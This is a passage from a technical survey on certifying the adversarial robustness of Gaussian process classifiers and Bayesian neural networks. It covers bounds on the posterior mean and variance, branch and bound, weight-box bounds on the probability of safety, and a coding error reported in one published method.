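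| Bounds on the mean over [0.5, 1] | No split | One split at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Each kernel value separately | [0.754, 1.205] | [0.862, 1.102] |
| Linear bounds | [0.950, 1.010] | [0.971, 0.989] |
| True range | [0.977, 0.982] | [0.977, 0.982] |

Splitting T and taking the worst bound over the parts tightens the bounds from both methods. One split cuts the excess width of the linear bounds to about a quarter, but only halves that of the separate bounds. With x* = 0.75, the linear bounds certify that the mean moves by at most 0.032 without a split and 0.011 with one. The separate bounds certify only that it moves by at most 0.12 after the split.

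Similar decompositions exist for the rational quadratic, periodic and common Matérn kernels, and for sums and products of kernels. If the kernel function is convex in one part of its range and concave in another, the method finds bounding lines for each part separately and then merges them.

The variance is harder to bound. It equals the prior variance minus the quadratic form r S rᵀ, where r holds the kernel values between x and the training inputs, and S = (K + σ²I)⁻¹. To find an upper bound on the variance, Patanè and colleagues minimise this quadratic form over all r that the linear bounds allow. The problem is convex, so standard solvers find the global minimum.

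A lower bound on the variance requires maximising the same quadratic form, which is NP-hard, so the method computes a safe estimate instead. It rotates the variables so that the form becomes a sum of separate squares, finds the range of each rotated variable, replaces each square with a straight line that bounds it, and solves the resulting linear program. With N training points this takes 2N + 1 linear programs, or 2,001 for a thousand points. Regression certificates need only the mean, so they take much less computation than classification certificates that also need the variance.

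Even in the small example, letting the two kernel values vary independently gives loose variance bounds of [0.06, 0.61], compared with a true range of [0.25, 0.40].

### From the latent function to class probabilities

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2020) uses such bounds to find the lowest and highest class probabilities over T. With two classes and the probit function, the class probability is Φ(m/√(1 + v)), where m and v are the latent mean and variance, so bounds on m and v bound it directly. If the probit function has a scale λ, λ⁻² replaces the 1. A larger v pulls the probability towards 0.5, so the lower bound on the probability combines the lowest m with the highest v if that m is positive, and with the lowest v if it is negative.

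Suppose the latent mean lies between 1 and 1.5 over T and the variance between 0.5 and 3. The probability is at least Φ(1/√4) = 0.69 and at most Φ(1.5/√1.5) = 0.89. If the mean could fall to −0.5, the lower bound would be Φ(−0.5/√1.5) = 0.34.

The logistic sigmoid has no such closed form. Patanè and colleagues proved that the same combinations of mean and variance give the extremes, so each bound requires only a single one-dimensional integral.

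Certifying only the label often takes less computation. Both squashing functions are symmetric around zero, so the averaged probability of a class exceeds 0.5 exactly when its latent mean is positive. A positive lower bound on the mean therefore proves that the label cannot change in T, whatever the variance. The computationally demanding variance bounds matter when S also requires a certain level of confidence, when one kind of error is worse than the other, or when there are more than two classes.

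For other increasing squashing functions σ, Blaas and colleagues cut the latent axis into intervals [aᵢ, bᵢ]. Within an interval, σ is at least σ(aᵢ), so the probability anywhere in T satisfies

π(x) ≥ Σ σ(aᵢ) × (smallest Gaussian mass in [aᵢ, bᵢ])

where the smallest mass is over all means and variances within their bounds. It occurs when the mean is as far as possible from the interval's midpoint and the variance is at one end of its range. For an upper bound, the method uses σ(bᵢ) and the largest mass, which requires the mean to be as close to the midpoint as possible.

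This approach is more general but looser than the closed form. With the same ranges for the mean and variance, and the axis cut into four intervals at −0.67, 0 and 0.67, where the probit function equals 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the lower bound is only 0.49 instead of 0.69. That is too low to certify a label that can be proved from the sign of the mean alone. The interval from 0 to 0.67 has its smallest mass at mean 1.5 and variance 0.5, but the interval above 0.67 has its smallest mass at mean 1 and variance 3, and no single input can have both pairs of values. Shrinking T removes this error, but using more intervals does not.

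With more than two classes, each class has its own latent value, so the method uses boxes instead of intervals. The softmax probability of a class is smallest at the corner of a box where that class's latent value is lowest and all the others are highest. The method bounds the Gaussian mass in a box by factoring the Gaussian into one-dimensional Gaussians, each conditional on the latent values of the remaining classes, and bounding each factor. It certifies the label if the predicted class's lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every other class. This test can fail for a robust model, because the two extremes may occur at different inputs. It also needs a lot of computation. For an error of ε, two classes need about 2/ε intervals, while C classes need on the order of 1/ε^C boxes. At an error of 0.01, this is 200 intervals for two classes and around a million boxes for three.

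### Refining the bounds by splitting T

Branch and bound tightens these bounds to any chosen precision ε. To find the lowest class probability over T, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Take the region with the lowest lower bound. At the start, the only region is T.
2. Bound the posterior mean and variance over the region, and use them to compute a lower bound on the probability.
3. Evaluate the GP at a few inputs in the region. Each value is an upper bound on the minimum. The inputs where the mean and variance bounds reach their extremes are good candidates.
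4. If the gap between the two bounds is larger than ε, cut the region in half along a randomly chosen input and return both halves to the list.
5. Stop when the overall gap is at most ε.

The bounds are valid at every step, so a user can stop early and still have a sound certificate. If one of the evaluated inputs has a probability below 0.5 for the original class, the search has found an adversarial example and can stop.

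The convergence theorem states that, for any ε > 0, there are a partition of the latent axis and a size r̄ such that the gap is at most ε in every region of diameter below r̄. The proof splits the error into two parts. Cutting the latent axis into M intervals, equally spaced in σ, contributes at most 1/M, so 2/ε intervals keep this part to at most ε/2. The other part comes from variation in the mean and variance within the region and vanishes as the region shrinks. Since T is bounded, finitely many cuts of T make every region small enough.

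However, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs that vary. Halving the range of each of ten pixels gives 1,024 regions, and halving the range of all 196 pixels in a 14 × 14 image would give about 10^59. Fixed inputs add no regions, which is why the published experiments on images change only a few pixels. A user could compute bounds for a whole image without splitting, and they would still be sound, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that the bounds are close to the true range.

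### What the experiments found

Patanè and colleagues trained two-class GPs on four datasets, each with a squared-exponential kernel:

| Dataset | Inputs that vary | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points in two dimensions | 2 | 98% |
| SPAM, emails described by 11 features | 11 | 93% |
| MNIST, threes against eights | pixels in selected patches | 98% |
| FashionMNIST, T-shirts against shirts | pixels in selected patches | 90% |

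The image models used 1,000 training images, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. Three-class versions reached 93% on MNIST and 85% on FashionMNIST. These problems are small by current standards, partly because exact GP training time grows with the cube of the number of training points.

Blaas and colleagues measured running times on a laptop, averaged over 50 MNIST images, with a tolerance of 0.025. When each selected pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the time rose from under 5 seconds to almost 250 seconds as the number of pixels grew beyond seven. With changes of up to 0.125, the computation took only a few seconds for ten pixels. The running time therefore depends on the size of T as well as its dimension, since a GP that is nearly linear over T needs few splits. With five pixels, the computation took under 2 seconds even at a tolerance of 0.01.

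Both papers compared the bounds with a gradient-based attack on GPs. In the later paper, branch and bound found an adversarial example for one test point from each of the four datasets, once T was large enough. The gradient-based attack failed on the synthetic point, where the gradient points away from the decision boundary, so following it never leads to a misclassification, however large T is. It also failed on the MNIST digit and underestimated the worst case on the FashionMNIST image. It worked well only on the SPAM point, where the GP was locally linear. The comparison covers only four points. The attack also relies on a linear approximation of the model, so an iterative attack with random restarts might have done better.

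The bounds can also measure which inputs matter most to a prediction. For each input, Patanè and colleagues computed how the highest and lowest class probabilities change when that input rises or falls. They compared this method with LIME, which is widely used to explain a prediction by fitting a linear model around it. On six images from the three-class datasets, they changed the pixels each method ranked most important and counted how many changes it took to alter the label. LIME's pixels always took more changes, sometimes more than three times as many, which made the model look more robust than it was.

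Their most interesting finding is that the models were more robust with expectation propagation (EP) than with the Laplace approximation. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian at the posterior's peak, while EP adjusts the mean and variance using the whole distribution and is usually more accurate. For 50 test points per dataset, they computed the difference between the highest and lowest class probabilities over T. The differences were about five times smaller with EP on the synthetic data and MNIST, and slightly smaller on SPAM. More steps of tuning the kernel's parameters also made the models more robust.

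Blaas and colleagues checked the accuracy of the two approximations by measuring their distance from an HMC posterior:

| Dataset | Laplace | EP |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| SPAM | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| MNIST | 0.52 | 0.32 |

EP was closer to HMC on all three datasets. The two approximations differed least on SPAM, where their robustness was also most similar. These results agree with the theory that exact Bayesian inference resists gradient-based attacks, but three datasets are weak evidence for a general rule. A model that gives every input a probability of 0.5 would count as perfectly robust because its difference would be zero, so the measure should be read together with accuracy.

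### Approximate and sparse Gaussian processes

In regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior can be computed exactly, so the certificate applies to the GP that the modeller specified. In classification, it applies to the Gaussian approximation of the latent posterior. As with BNNs, this approximation is the right model to certify if the deployed system uses it.

Sparse GPs summarise a large training set with a smaller set of inducing points. Their posterior mean and variance have the same form as those of an ordinary GP, with a different matrix S and vector t, so the same bounding method applies. It also takes less computation, because it needs linear bounds only for the inducing points. With 7,500 training points and 500 inducing points, the method bounds 500 kernel values instead of 7,500.

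Patanè and colleagues tested three sparse approximations (FIC, DTC and VAR) on MNIST and FashionMNIST, using 250 to 7,500 training points and 100 to 500 inducing points. More training data generally made the FIC and VAR models more robust. It made the DTC models slightly less robust on MNIST and did not change their robustness on FashionMNIST. Adding inducing points improved accuracy but had little effect on robustness. The VAR models became numerically unstable beyond 2,500 training points, and the extra noise added to stabilise them reduced their robustness. These results compare different models, so they do not show how close any sparse model is to the full GP.

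Numerical error could also create a gap between the theorem and the software. The upper bound on the variance requires the exact minimum of a convex problem, but a solver usually stops slightly above it. Using the solver's value directly would make the variance bound slightly too low. A careful implementation would use a provable lower bound on the minimum, which many solvers also return, or add a safety margin.

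### Bounds that hold for every input

*Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2023; preprint 2019) gives a bound for the whole input domain of a two-class GP with a squared-exponential kernel, whereas the certificates above cover one neighbourhood at a time. The attacker can alter only a few inputs, and succeeds by turning a confidently classified example into a confident mistake.

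A domain-wide bound is useful here because it limits the total effect of changing several inputs. If changing any single input, from any starting point, can move the latent mean by at most 0.5, an attacker who needs to move it by 2 must change at least four inputs. A bound that held only near the original example would not support this argument, because the first change may move the example outside the region where the bound holds.

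Patanè and colleagues object that this approach considers only the latent mean and ignores the variance. This matters little for the predicted label, which depends only on the sign of the mean, but the variance also affects whether a mistake is confident. Branch and bound gives nearly exact answers for small changes to a few chosen inputs, while the bound of Smith and colleagues covers unfamiliar examples without a new calculation for each. Smith and colleagues also explored other kernels and ways to improve the bound by altering the classifier, for example with sparse approximations. The bound gave useful values on many of their datasets, but not all.

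The more recent *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (Sabanayagam, Tsuchida et al., 2025) bounds the expected loss on new data when an attacker may move each input by a limited distance. Bayesian linear regression is a GP with a linear kernel, so the bound applies to a simple GP. The bound is on average loss over the data distribution, so it does not show that the prediction for any particular input is safe.

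## Bounding the share of safe networks with weight boxes

In a BNN, unlike a GP, all the randomness comes from the weights. Finding regions of weights in which every network is safe and adding up their posterior probabilities can therefore give a sound lower bound on P_safe. The algorithm below comes from Wicker and colleagues' 2020 paper, with extensions from their 2023 preprint and its shorter 2024 conference version.

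### The safe weight set

For a given specification (T, S), the maximal safe weight set H contains all the weight vectors whose networks satisfy it:

H = { w : f^w(x) ∈ S for all x ∈ T }

Drawing a robust network from the posterior is the same event as drawing a weight vector from H. P_safe is therefore the posterior probability, or mass, of H:

P_safe(T, S) = ∫_H p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute H for a large network, but any subset of H has a mass of at most P_safe, so any set of safe weights whose mass is easy to calculate gives a lower bound. Boxes are convenient because interval methods can check a whole box at once and the mass of a box has a simple formula when the weights are independent.

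Consider the network f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x), whose weights have independent Gaussian posteriors with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. T is [0.9, 1.1], and S contains all outputs of at least 0.5. With positive weights, the output is smallest at x = 0.9, so H consists of the positive pairs with 0.9 · w₁ · w₂ ≥ 0.5, or w₁w₂ ≥ 0.556. The border of H is a hyperbola that passes well below the mean (1, 1). Numerical integration gives P_safe ≈ 0.9998.

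### The algorithm

The lower bound takes five steps.

1. Draw a weight vector w′ from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it, in which each weight ranges from w′ⱼ − γσⱼ to w′ⱼ + γσⱼ. Here σⱼ is the posterior standard deviation of weight j, and γ is the weight margin.
3. Push T and the box through the network together. This gives output limits that hold for every input in T and every weight vector in the box.
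4. Keep the box if these limits lie inside S, and discard it otherwise.
5. After N draws, add up the posterior mass of the boxes that remain, provided that they do not overlap.

The algorithm uses random draws only to choose where to look for safe weights. Interval arithmetic then proves that each box it keeps is safe, so the bound holds with certainty rather than high probability, though its value can differ between runs.

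In the example, suppose the box is centred on the mean. All quantities are positive, so the lowest output is the product of the lowest input and the two lowest weights. At a margin of 2, this is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576.

| Weight margin | Range of each weight | Lowest output | Mass of the box | Lower bound on P_safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.90, 1.10] | 0.729 | 0.466 | 0.466 |
| 2 | [0.80, 1.20] | 0.576 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
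| 2.5 | [0.75, 1.25] | 0.506 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 3 | [0.70, 1.30] | 0.441 | 0.995 | 0 |

A wider box has more mass but is more likely to contain an unsafe network. At a margin of 3, the corner where both weights are 0.7 gives an output of 0.441, so the algorithm discards the whole box, although nearly all the networks in it are safe. The best margin here is about 2.54, and finding it takes trial and error. Batten and colleagues automate the search by growing each box until it fails the check.

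Several boxes can cover more of H than one. In this network larger weights only raise the output, so the box in which both weights are at least 0.75 is safe without upper limits, and its mass is 0.988. A second box, with w₁ between 0.65 and 0.75 and w₂ at least 0.86, is also safe, and so is the same box with the two weights exchanged. The three boxes do not overlap, so their masses add up to 0.9986. More boxes would follow the hyperbola more closely.

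The published pseudocode multiplies γ by the variance of each weight, while the experiments state their margins in standard deviations. Both choices are sound, but they give very different boxes. In the example, the variance is 0.01, so multiplying it by a γ of 2 gives a box that extends 0.02 on each side of its center and has a mass of 0.025, compared with 0.911 for a margin of 2 standard deviations.

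T may also consist of several separate boxes, as in one of the aircraft collision-avoidance properties that Wicker and colleagues tested. They bound P_safe for each part and combine the results with the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities. Three parts with bounds of 0.99 each would give 0.97 for all of T. Keeping only the weight boxes that pass the check on every part gives a tighter bound, because a network that fails on two parts is not counted twice.

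### The mass of a box

If the posterior weights are independent Gaussians, the mass of a box is the product of one factor per weight. For a box with lower limits lⱼ and upper limits uⱼ,

P(box) = ∏ⱼ ½ [ erf((uⱼ − μⱼ)/(√2 σⱼ)) − erf((lⱼ − μⱼ)/(√2 σⱼ)) ]

where μⱼ is the posterior mean of weight j. The error function erf is a standard function related to the normal distribution function by Φ(z) = ½ (1 + erf(z/√2)), so each factor is the probability that one weight falls within its range. At a margin of 2 around the mean, each factor is erf(√2) = 0.9545, and the product of two factors is 0.911.

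A box centred on a random draw usually has less mass than one centred on the mean. Suppose the draw is w₁ = 1.1 and w₂ = 0.95, again with a margin of 2 standard deviations. The box is safe, since its lowest output is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.61. It covers w₁ from one standard deviation below its mean to three above, which has probability 0.840, and w₂ from 2.5 below to 1.5 above, which has probability 0.927. Its mass is the product of these probabilities, only 0.78. Because the probabilities multiply, the effect of the margin also grows quickly with the number of weights.

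### Interval bounds when the weights vary

Interval bound propagation (IBP) for a fixed network uses the sign of each weight to decide which end of an input interval gives the smallest product. If the weight is an interval too, its sign may be unknown. Let a neuron compute

ζᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ zⱼ + bᵢ

where zⱼ are the outputs of the previous layer, Wᵢⱼ the weights and bᵢ the bias, each within its own interval. For a fixed zⱼ the product Wᵢⱼzⱼ is linear in the weight, and for a fixed weight it is linear in zⱼ. Its extremes must therefore lie at the corners of the rectangle formed by the two intervals, so it is enough to compute four products and take the smallest and the largest.

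For example, if a weight lies in [−0.2, 0.4] and its input in [1, 3], the four products of their limits are −0.2, −0.6, 0.4 and 1.2, so the weight times the input lies in [−0.6, 1.2]. The lower limit of ζᵢ is the sum of the smallest products plus the lower limit of the bias, and the upper limit is the sum of the largest products plus the upper limit of the bias. Applying an increasing activation function to these two limits gives the limits of its output, as in a network with fixed weights.

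Propagating one box takes time proportional to K · n · m, where K is the number of hidden layers and n × m is the size of the largest weight matrix. The mass of the box is a product with one factor per weight. In their total for N boxes, Wicker and colleagues multiply the propagation time by the number of weights, but the two calculations run one after the other, so their times add. The mass calculation therefore does not dominate the running time unless the boxes overlap.

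Four products per term are slow on graphics processors, which are fastest at ordinary matrix multiplication. Wicker and colleagues point to a quicker scheme in Wicker's thesis, adapted from earlier work on interval arithmetic. It extends the centre-and-radius form of IBP to interval weights, with c for the centres and r for the radii:

centre = c_W · c_z and radius = |c_W| · r_z + r_W · |c_z| + r_W · r_z

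The resulting interval always contains the exact one, but it can be up to 1.5 times as wide at each multiplication. In the example, the quicker scheme certifies margins only up to about 1.67, compared with 2.54 for the exact products. It also lowers the best bound from a single box around the mean from 0.98 to 0.82.

The order of the calculations matters in the last layer as well. Suppose the last hidden value lies in [1, 2], its weight for the correct class lies in [0.9, 1.1], and its weight for a rival class lies in [0.4, 0.6]. Bounding the two scores separately gives at least 0.9 for the correct class and at most 1.2 for the rival, so the check fails. Subtracting the weights first gives a difference of at least 0.3, and since the hidden value is at least 1, the correct class leads by at least 0.3. For this reason, Wicker and colleagues build the linear inequalities that define S into the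 last layer.

Convolutional layers use the same weight at many positions in the image. Wicker and colleagues rewrite these layers as fully connected ones. IBP then allows the copies of a weight to take different values within its interval, which is sound but loosens the bounds. The mass formula must still count each shared weight only once.

### Linear bounds when the weights vary

In a BNN, linear bound propagation (LBP) uses linear bounds that depend on the weights as well as the input. These must bound two sources of non-linearity, the activation functions and the products of weights and neuron outputs.

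LBP encloses each activation function between two straight lines over the range of its input. If the input ζ to a ReLU lies in [−1, 3], for example, the line 0.75ζ + 0.75 bounds the ReLU from above over this range and the constant 0 bounds it from below.

For a product, LBP uses McCormick's inequalities. Let the weight W lie in [W^L, W^U] and the neuron output z in [z^L, z^U]. Neither W − W^L nor z − z^L can be negative, so their product is at least zero. Multiplying it out gives

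Wz ≥ W^L z + W z^L − W^L z^L

In the same way, (W^U − W)(z − z^L) ≥ 0 gives

Wz ≤ W^U z + W z^L − W^U z^L

Both right-hand sides are linear in W and z. LBP replaces z with its linear bound from the previous layer, using the lower or upper bound depending on the sign of z's coefficient. After the last layer, the output has lower and upper bounds that are linear in x and all the weights. Their extremes over T and the box are easy to find because each variable is at one end of its interval.

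Suppose two hidden neurons compute w₁x and w₂x, and the output is the difference between them. Let x range over [0.9, 1.1] and both weights over [0.95, 1.05]. IBP finds that each neuron lies in [0.855, 1.155], so the output must lie in [−0.30, 0.30]. LBP combines the lower inequality for the first neuron with the upper one for the second:

w₁x − w₂x ≥ −0.1x + 0.9w₁ − 0.9w₂ + 0.09

The smallest value of the right-hand side is −0.11, at x = 1.1, w₁ = 0.95 and w₂ = 1.05. By symmetry the largest value is 0.11, and these are the exact limits of the output.

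LBP is usually, but not always, tighter than IBP. If W and z both range over [−1, 1], the lower McCormick inequality is Wz ≥ −z − W − 1, whose right-hand side has a minimum of −3. IBP gives −1, the true minimum of the product. Both bounds are sound, so an implementation can compute both and keep the tighter one.

LBP requires computation proportional to K² · n · m, because each layer's bounds also involve the weights of all the layers before it. In the collision-avoidance experiment of Wicker and colleagues, LBP took about five times as long as IBP and raised one lower bound from 0.970 to 0.987. In the two-weight example, the two methods give the same result for the boxes in the table, because each quantity enters the calculation only once and none is negative.

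### Upper bounds from unsafe boxes

An upper bound on P_safe helps to tell whether a low lower bound comes from a vulnerable BNN or from a loose method. Let K now stand for the set of all weight vectors whose networks violate the specification somewhere in T. Every network is either in H or in K, so P_safe is 1 minus the mass of K, and any collection of separate boxes inside K gives an upper bound:

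P_safe(T, S) ≤ 1 − Σᵢ P(Kᵢ)

A box counts as unsafe only if every network in it fails. This can be proved without checking all of T, because a network fails if even one input in T gives an unacceptable output.

1. Draw a weight vector and build a box around it, as before.
2. Run an attack such as projected gradient descent on the network at the centre of the box, to find an input x′ in T that it handles badly.
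3. Push the single input x′ and the whole box through the network.
4. Count the box as unsafe if the output limits lie entirely outside S.

For a classifier, the last condition holds if some other class scores higher than the correct one for every weight vector in the box. Any x′ that passes the last step proves the box unsafe, so the attack does not have to find the worst input. A weak attack makes the upper bound looser but still valid.

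Suppose the specification in the example is stricter, so that S contains only outputs of at least 0.8. P_safe is then about 0.78. If the algorithm draws the network with both weights equal to 0.8 and uses a margin of 1.4, each weight in the box lies in [0.66, 0.94]. The attack moves the input down to 0.9, where the highest output in the box is 0.9 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.795. This is below 0.8, so every network in the box fails at this input. The mass of the box is 0.075, so P_safe is at most 0.925.

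Propagating all of T through the same box would prove nothing, because the output reaches 0.97 at x = 1.1. However, testing only one input can miss unsafe boxes. If half of the networks in a box fail only at one input and the other half only at another, all of them are unsafe, but no single x′ proves it. Smaller boxes can solve this problem.

A box that fails the safety check is not necessarily unsafe. The main text of Wicker and colleagues is ambiguous on this point because it describes unsafe boxes as those whose output "is not" a subset of S. Their pseudocode uses the correct condition, that no output in the computed range belongs to S. Under the original specification, the box with a margin of 3 fails the safety check and has a mass of 0.995, so counting it as unsafe would give an upper bound of 0.005 on a probability of 0.9998.

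Attacks on sampled networks cannot replace the boxes when the posterior is Gaussian, because any single weight vector has probability zero. Successful attacks on a thousand sampled networks do not prove that any definite amount of posterior probability lies on unsafe networks. They give only a statistical upper bound on the share of safe ones.

### Overlapping boxes

Random draws can produce boxes that overlap, and adding their masses then counts the shared part more than once. With S still requiring outputs of at least 0.8, suppose the algorithm draws the weight vectors (1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0) and uses a margin of 1.5:

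- Box A has w₁ in [0.85, 1.15] and w₂ in [1.05, 1.35].
- Box B has w₁ in [1.05, 1.35] and w₂ in [0.85, 1.15].

The lowest output in each box is 0.9 × 0.85 × 1.05 = 0.803, so both are safe. Each has a mass of 0.267. They overlap in the square where both weights lie between 1.05 and 1.15, which has a mass of 0.058.

| How the masses are combined | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the two masses | 0.534 |
| Add them and subtract the overlap | 0.476 |
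| Merge the ranges of each weight | 0.870 |
| True P_safe | 0.78 |

The sum of 0.534 is higher than the mass of the two boxes. It happens to be below P_safe here, but that is not guaranteed. If the algorithm drew box A four times, the sum would be 1.07, which is too large to be a probability.

Subtracting the overlap is exact for two boxes. For more boxes, let M₁ be the sum of the individual masses, M₂ the sum of the masses shared by each pair, M₃ the sum for each group of three, and so on. The exact mass of the union is M₁ − M₂ + M₃ − …, which takes too long to compute for many boxes. By the Bonferroni inequalities, stopping after an even number of terms never overestimates the mass, and stopping after an odd number never underestimates it. A lower bound on P_safe must therefore use an even number of terms, such as M₁ − M₂. The upper bound must do the same for the unsafe boxes, because it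 subtracts their mass from 1 and must not overestimate it.

The overlap of any number of boxes is either a box or empty, so the mass formula applies to every term. Wicker and colleagues print the inequality with its signs reversed, starting with −M₁, which would give −0.476 for boxes A and B.

M₁ − M₂ can be a poor bound if many boxes overlap heavily. Ten copies of a box with mass 0.9 have M₁ = 9 and M₂ = 45 × 0.9 = 40.5, so the bound is −31.5, although any single box gives a lower bound of 0.9. Leaving out boxes keeps the bound valid, so an implementation can search for a subset with little overlap. It can also trim one box until it no longer overlaps another, since every part of a safe box is safe. The number of pairs also grows quickly. The 10,500 draws in the largest collision-avoidance run of 2020 could form 55 million pairs.

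Overlaps are less common in large networks, because two boxes are disjoint if their ranges for even one weight do not overlap. At a margin of 2.5, this happens for any given weight about four times in 10,000. Two randomly drawn boxes therefore overlap about two thirds of the time in a network with 1,000 independent weights, and practically never in one with 100,000.

### Why merging boxes is unsafe

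Merging the boxes one weight at a time can overestimate P_safe. In the example, w₁ ranges over [0.85, 1.15] in box A and over [1.05, 1.35] in box B, so its merged range is [0.85, 1.35]. The ranges for w₂ are the same. The resulting square has a mass of 0.870, which is more than the true P_safe of 0.78.

Two corners of the merged square lie outside both A and B, and the algorithm has not checked the networks there. One of these networks has both weights equal to 0.85 and outputs only 0.65 at x = 0.9, below the required 0.8. In general, merging the ranges of each weight also includes networks that take some weights from one box and the rest from another, and this can happen even if the boxes do not overlap. With three boxes and 1,000 weights, there are 3^1000 ways to choose a box for each weight, and the algorithm has checked only three of them.

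The 2020 paper calls for merging overlapping boxes "iteratively over each dimension", which does not rule out this mistake. Batten and colleagues found it in the code that accompanied the paper. For each weight, the code merged the ranges from all the safe boxes and computed the probability of the merged range, then multiplied these probabilities together. The correct order is to multiply the probabilities across the weights of each box before combining the boxes.

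Batten and colleagues consider the published algorithm correct, but conclude that an error in the code made the reported values of P_safe much too high. They asked two machine-learning researchers to check this part of the code, without suggesting that it might contain an error, and both found the same one. A bound from that code is therefore not sound unless the calculation has been corrected.

### Correlated weights

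The safety check covers every weight vector in the box, whatever its probability, so its result is the same for any posterior. The mass of the box is computed from the posterior, and the product formula for it holds only if the weights are independent. Some posterior approximations use a full covariance matrix, which allows the weights to be correlated.

The product formula can then be wrong in either direction. For example, if two weights have a correlation of 0.9 and a box covers values above the mean for the first and below the mean for the second, the product formula gives about 0.25. The true mass is 0.07, since strongly correlated weights are rarely on opposite sides of their means, so using 0.25 would make the certificate unsound.

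Boxes centred on the mean are an exception. By Šidák's inequality, if the weights are jointly Gaussian, the product formula never exceeds the true mass of such a box, whatever the correlations. The formula therefore gives a sound bound for a single box around the mean. But the algorithm usually centres its boxes on random draws, and the inequality does not cover those.

For full covariance matrices, Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating the mass by Monte Carlo sampling, drawing weight vectors and counting how many fall inside the safe boxes. Counting each draw once also avoids the problem of overlapping boxes. The check of each box is still sound, but the result is now a statistical guarantee with a margin of error, like the estimates by Cardelli and colleagues. An auditor could instead run a verifier directly on each drawn network. This takes more computation per draw but also counts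 robust networks that lie outside all the boxes, so the estimate of P_safe will usually be higher.

Axis-aligned boxes also fit correlated posteriors badly. If two weights tend to rise and fall together, most of the probability lies in a narrow diagonal band. A box long enough to cover the band also includes the low-probability corners on either side of it, and a single unsafe network in those corners makes the check fail.

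### Posteriors made of samples

An HMC posterior assigns each stored weight vector a probability, usually 1/N for N samples. For these posteriors, Wicker and colleagues set the margin to zero, so each box shrinks to a single weight vector. This requires no integral, and boxes for distinct samples cannot overlap. If the chain stays at one weight vector for several steps, that vector's probability is counted several times.

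With a margin of zero, each weight interval shrinks to a single point, and the check becomes ordinary verification of a fixed network. Any verifier can be used, including a complete one based on mixed-integer linear programming. The lower bound on P_safe is the share of stored networks that the verifier proves robust. Attacks now give a sound upper bound too, because each stored network has a definite probability, and a successful attack on it lowers the bound by that probability.

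Suppose HMC has stored 500 networks, of which a verifier proves 430 robust and an attack breaks 40 others. P_safe for this list lies between 0.86 and 0.92, with no sampling error. Given enough time, a complete verifier could decide whether the remaining 30 are robust.

With HMC, each check is quick, but the bound grows slowly. In the 2023 collision-avoidance experiments, computing the bounds took 0.07 seconds per input region with HMC and 0.54 seconds with variational inference. Wicker and colleagues attribute HMC's speed to the absence of overlaps. Each verified HMC sample adds only 1/N to the lower bound, so proving that P_safe is at least 0.98 for a list of 500 networks requires verifying at least 490 of them. With variational inference, Wicker and colleagues needed only one box for a bound of 0.8 on a network trained for robustness.

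The certificate covers only the stored networks, which is enough if the device uses exactly this list. If the device's operator continues the Markov chain and adds new samples, the certificate does not cover them, however close they are to networks that passed.

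## How tight weight-box bounds are, and how to check one

### How the mass shrinks as networks grow

At the same margin, a weight box captures much less posterior mass in a real network than in a two-weight example, because its mass is a product with one factor per weight. At a margin of 3 standard deviations, each weight stays within its range with probability 0.9973, so a box around the mean of a network with 1,000 independent weights has a mass of 0.9973^1000 ≈ 0.067 (Batten and colleagues give the limit as 0.08). A certificate that relies on this one box cannot prove a robustness probability above 0.067, even if every network in the posterior is robust.

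In general, a box with margin γ around the mean of n independent Gaussian weights has the mass erf(γ/√2)ⁿ.

| Margin | 1,000 weights | 100,000 weights | 1 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.067 | 10^−117 | 10^−1174 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.002 | 3 × 10^−28 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Margin needed for a mass of 0.9 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The last row grows slowly, but a small increase in the margin can turn a useless box into a useful one. With 100,000 weights, the mass is 0.002 at a margin of 4, 0.51 at 4.5 and 0.94 at 5. Someone who sets the margin by hand can easily miss this range.

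These figures are for the best possible centre. The algorithm usually centres its boxes on random draws, and the average mass of such a box is only erf(γ/2)ⁿ. Matching the mass of a box at the best centre takes a margin √2 times as large. With 1,000 weights, a margin of 3 gives an average mass of 10^−15 instead of 0.067, and an average mass of 0.9 takes a margin of 5.5 instead of 3.9. Drawing more boxes helps little, because N boxes together hold at most N times the mass of the box around the mean.

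Widening the margin from 3 to 5 standard deviations makes the safety check much harder to pass. Consider a neuron that adds up 784 inputs, all equal to 1, through independent weights with standard deviation σ. The sum has a standard deviation of √784 × σ = 28σ, but in a box with a margin of 5 it can move by 784 × 5σ = 3,920σ from its mean, or 140 of its own standard deviations. The box includes networks in which all 784 weights are five standard deviations from their means in the same direction. The posterior almost never produces such a network, but the whole box fails if even one network in it is unsafe.

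### The 2020 results and the error behind them

Given this, the first published bounds were surprisingly high. In 2020, Wicker and colleagues tested a BNN for vertical collision avoidance (VCAS), which advises a pilot whether to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The network had four inputs, 512 hidden neurons and nine possible advisories, so about 7,200 weights, and a test accuracy of 91%. They checked four properties. Two required the network to recommend a fast descent or a fast climb throughout regions where that is the right advice, and two required it never to recommend one of these manoeuvres in a region where it would be wrong. The lower bounds on P_safe ranged from 0.970 to 0.9999, and the slowest took about 12 minutes to compute.

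On MNIST, they allowed changes of up to 0.025 per pixel for networks with one hidden layer and 0.001 for networks with two. For a network with two layers of 256 neurons, they reported a P_safe above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images. For two layers of 512 neurons, the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. They concluded that the method could certify BNNs with millions of parameters.

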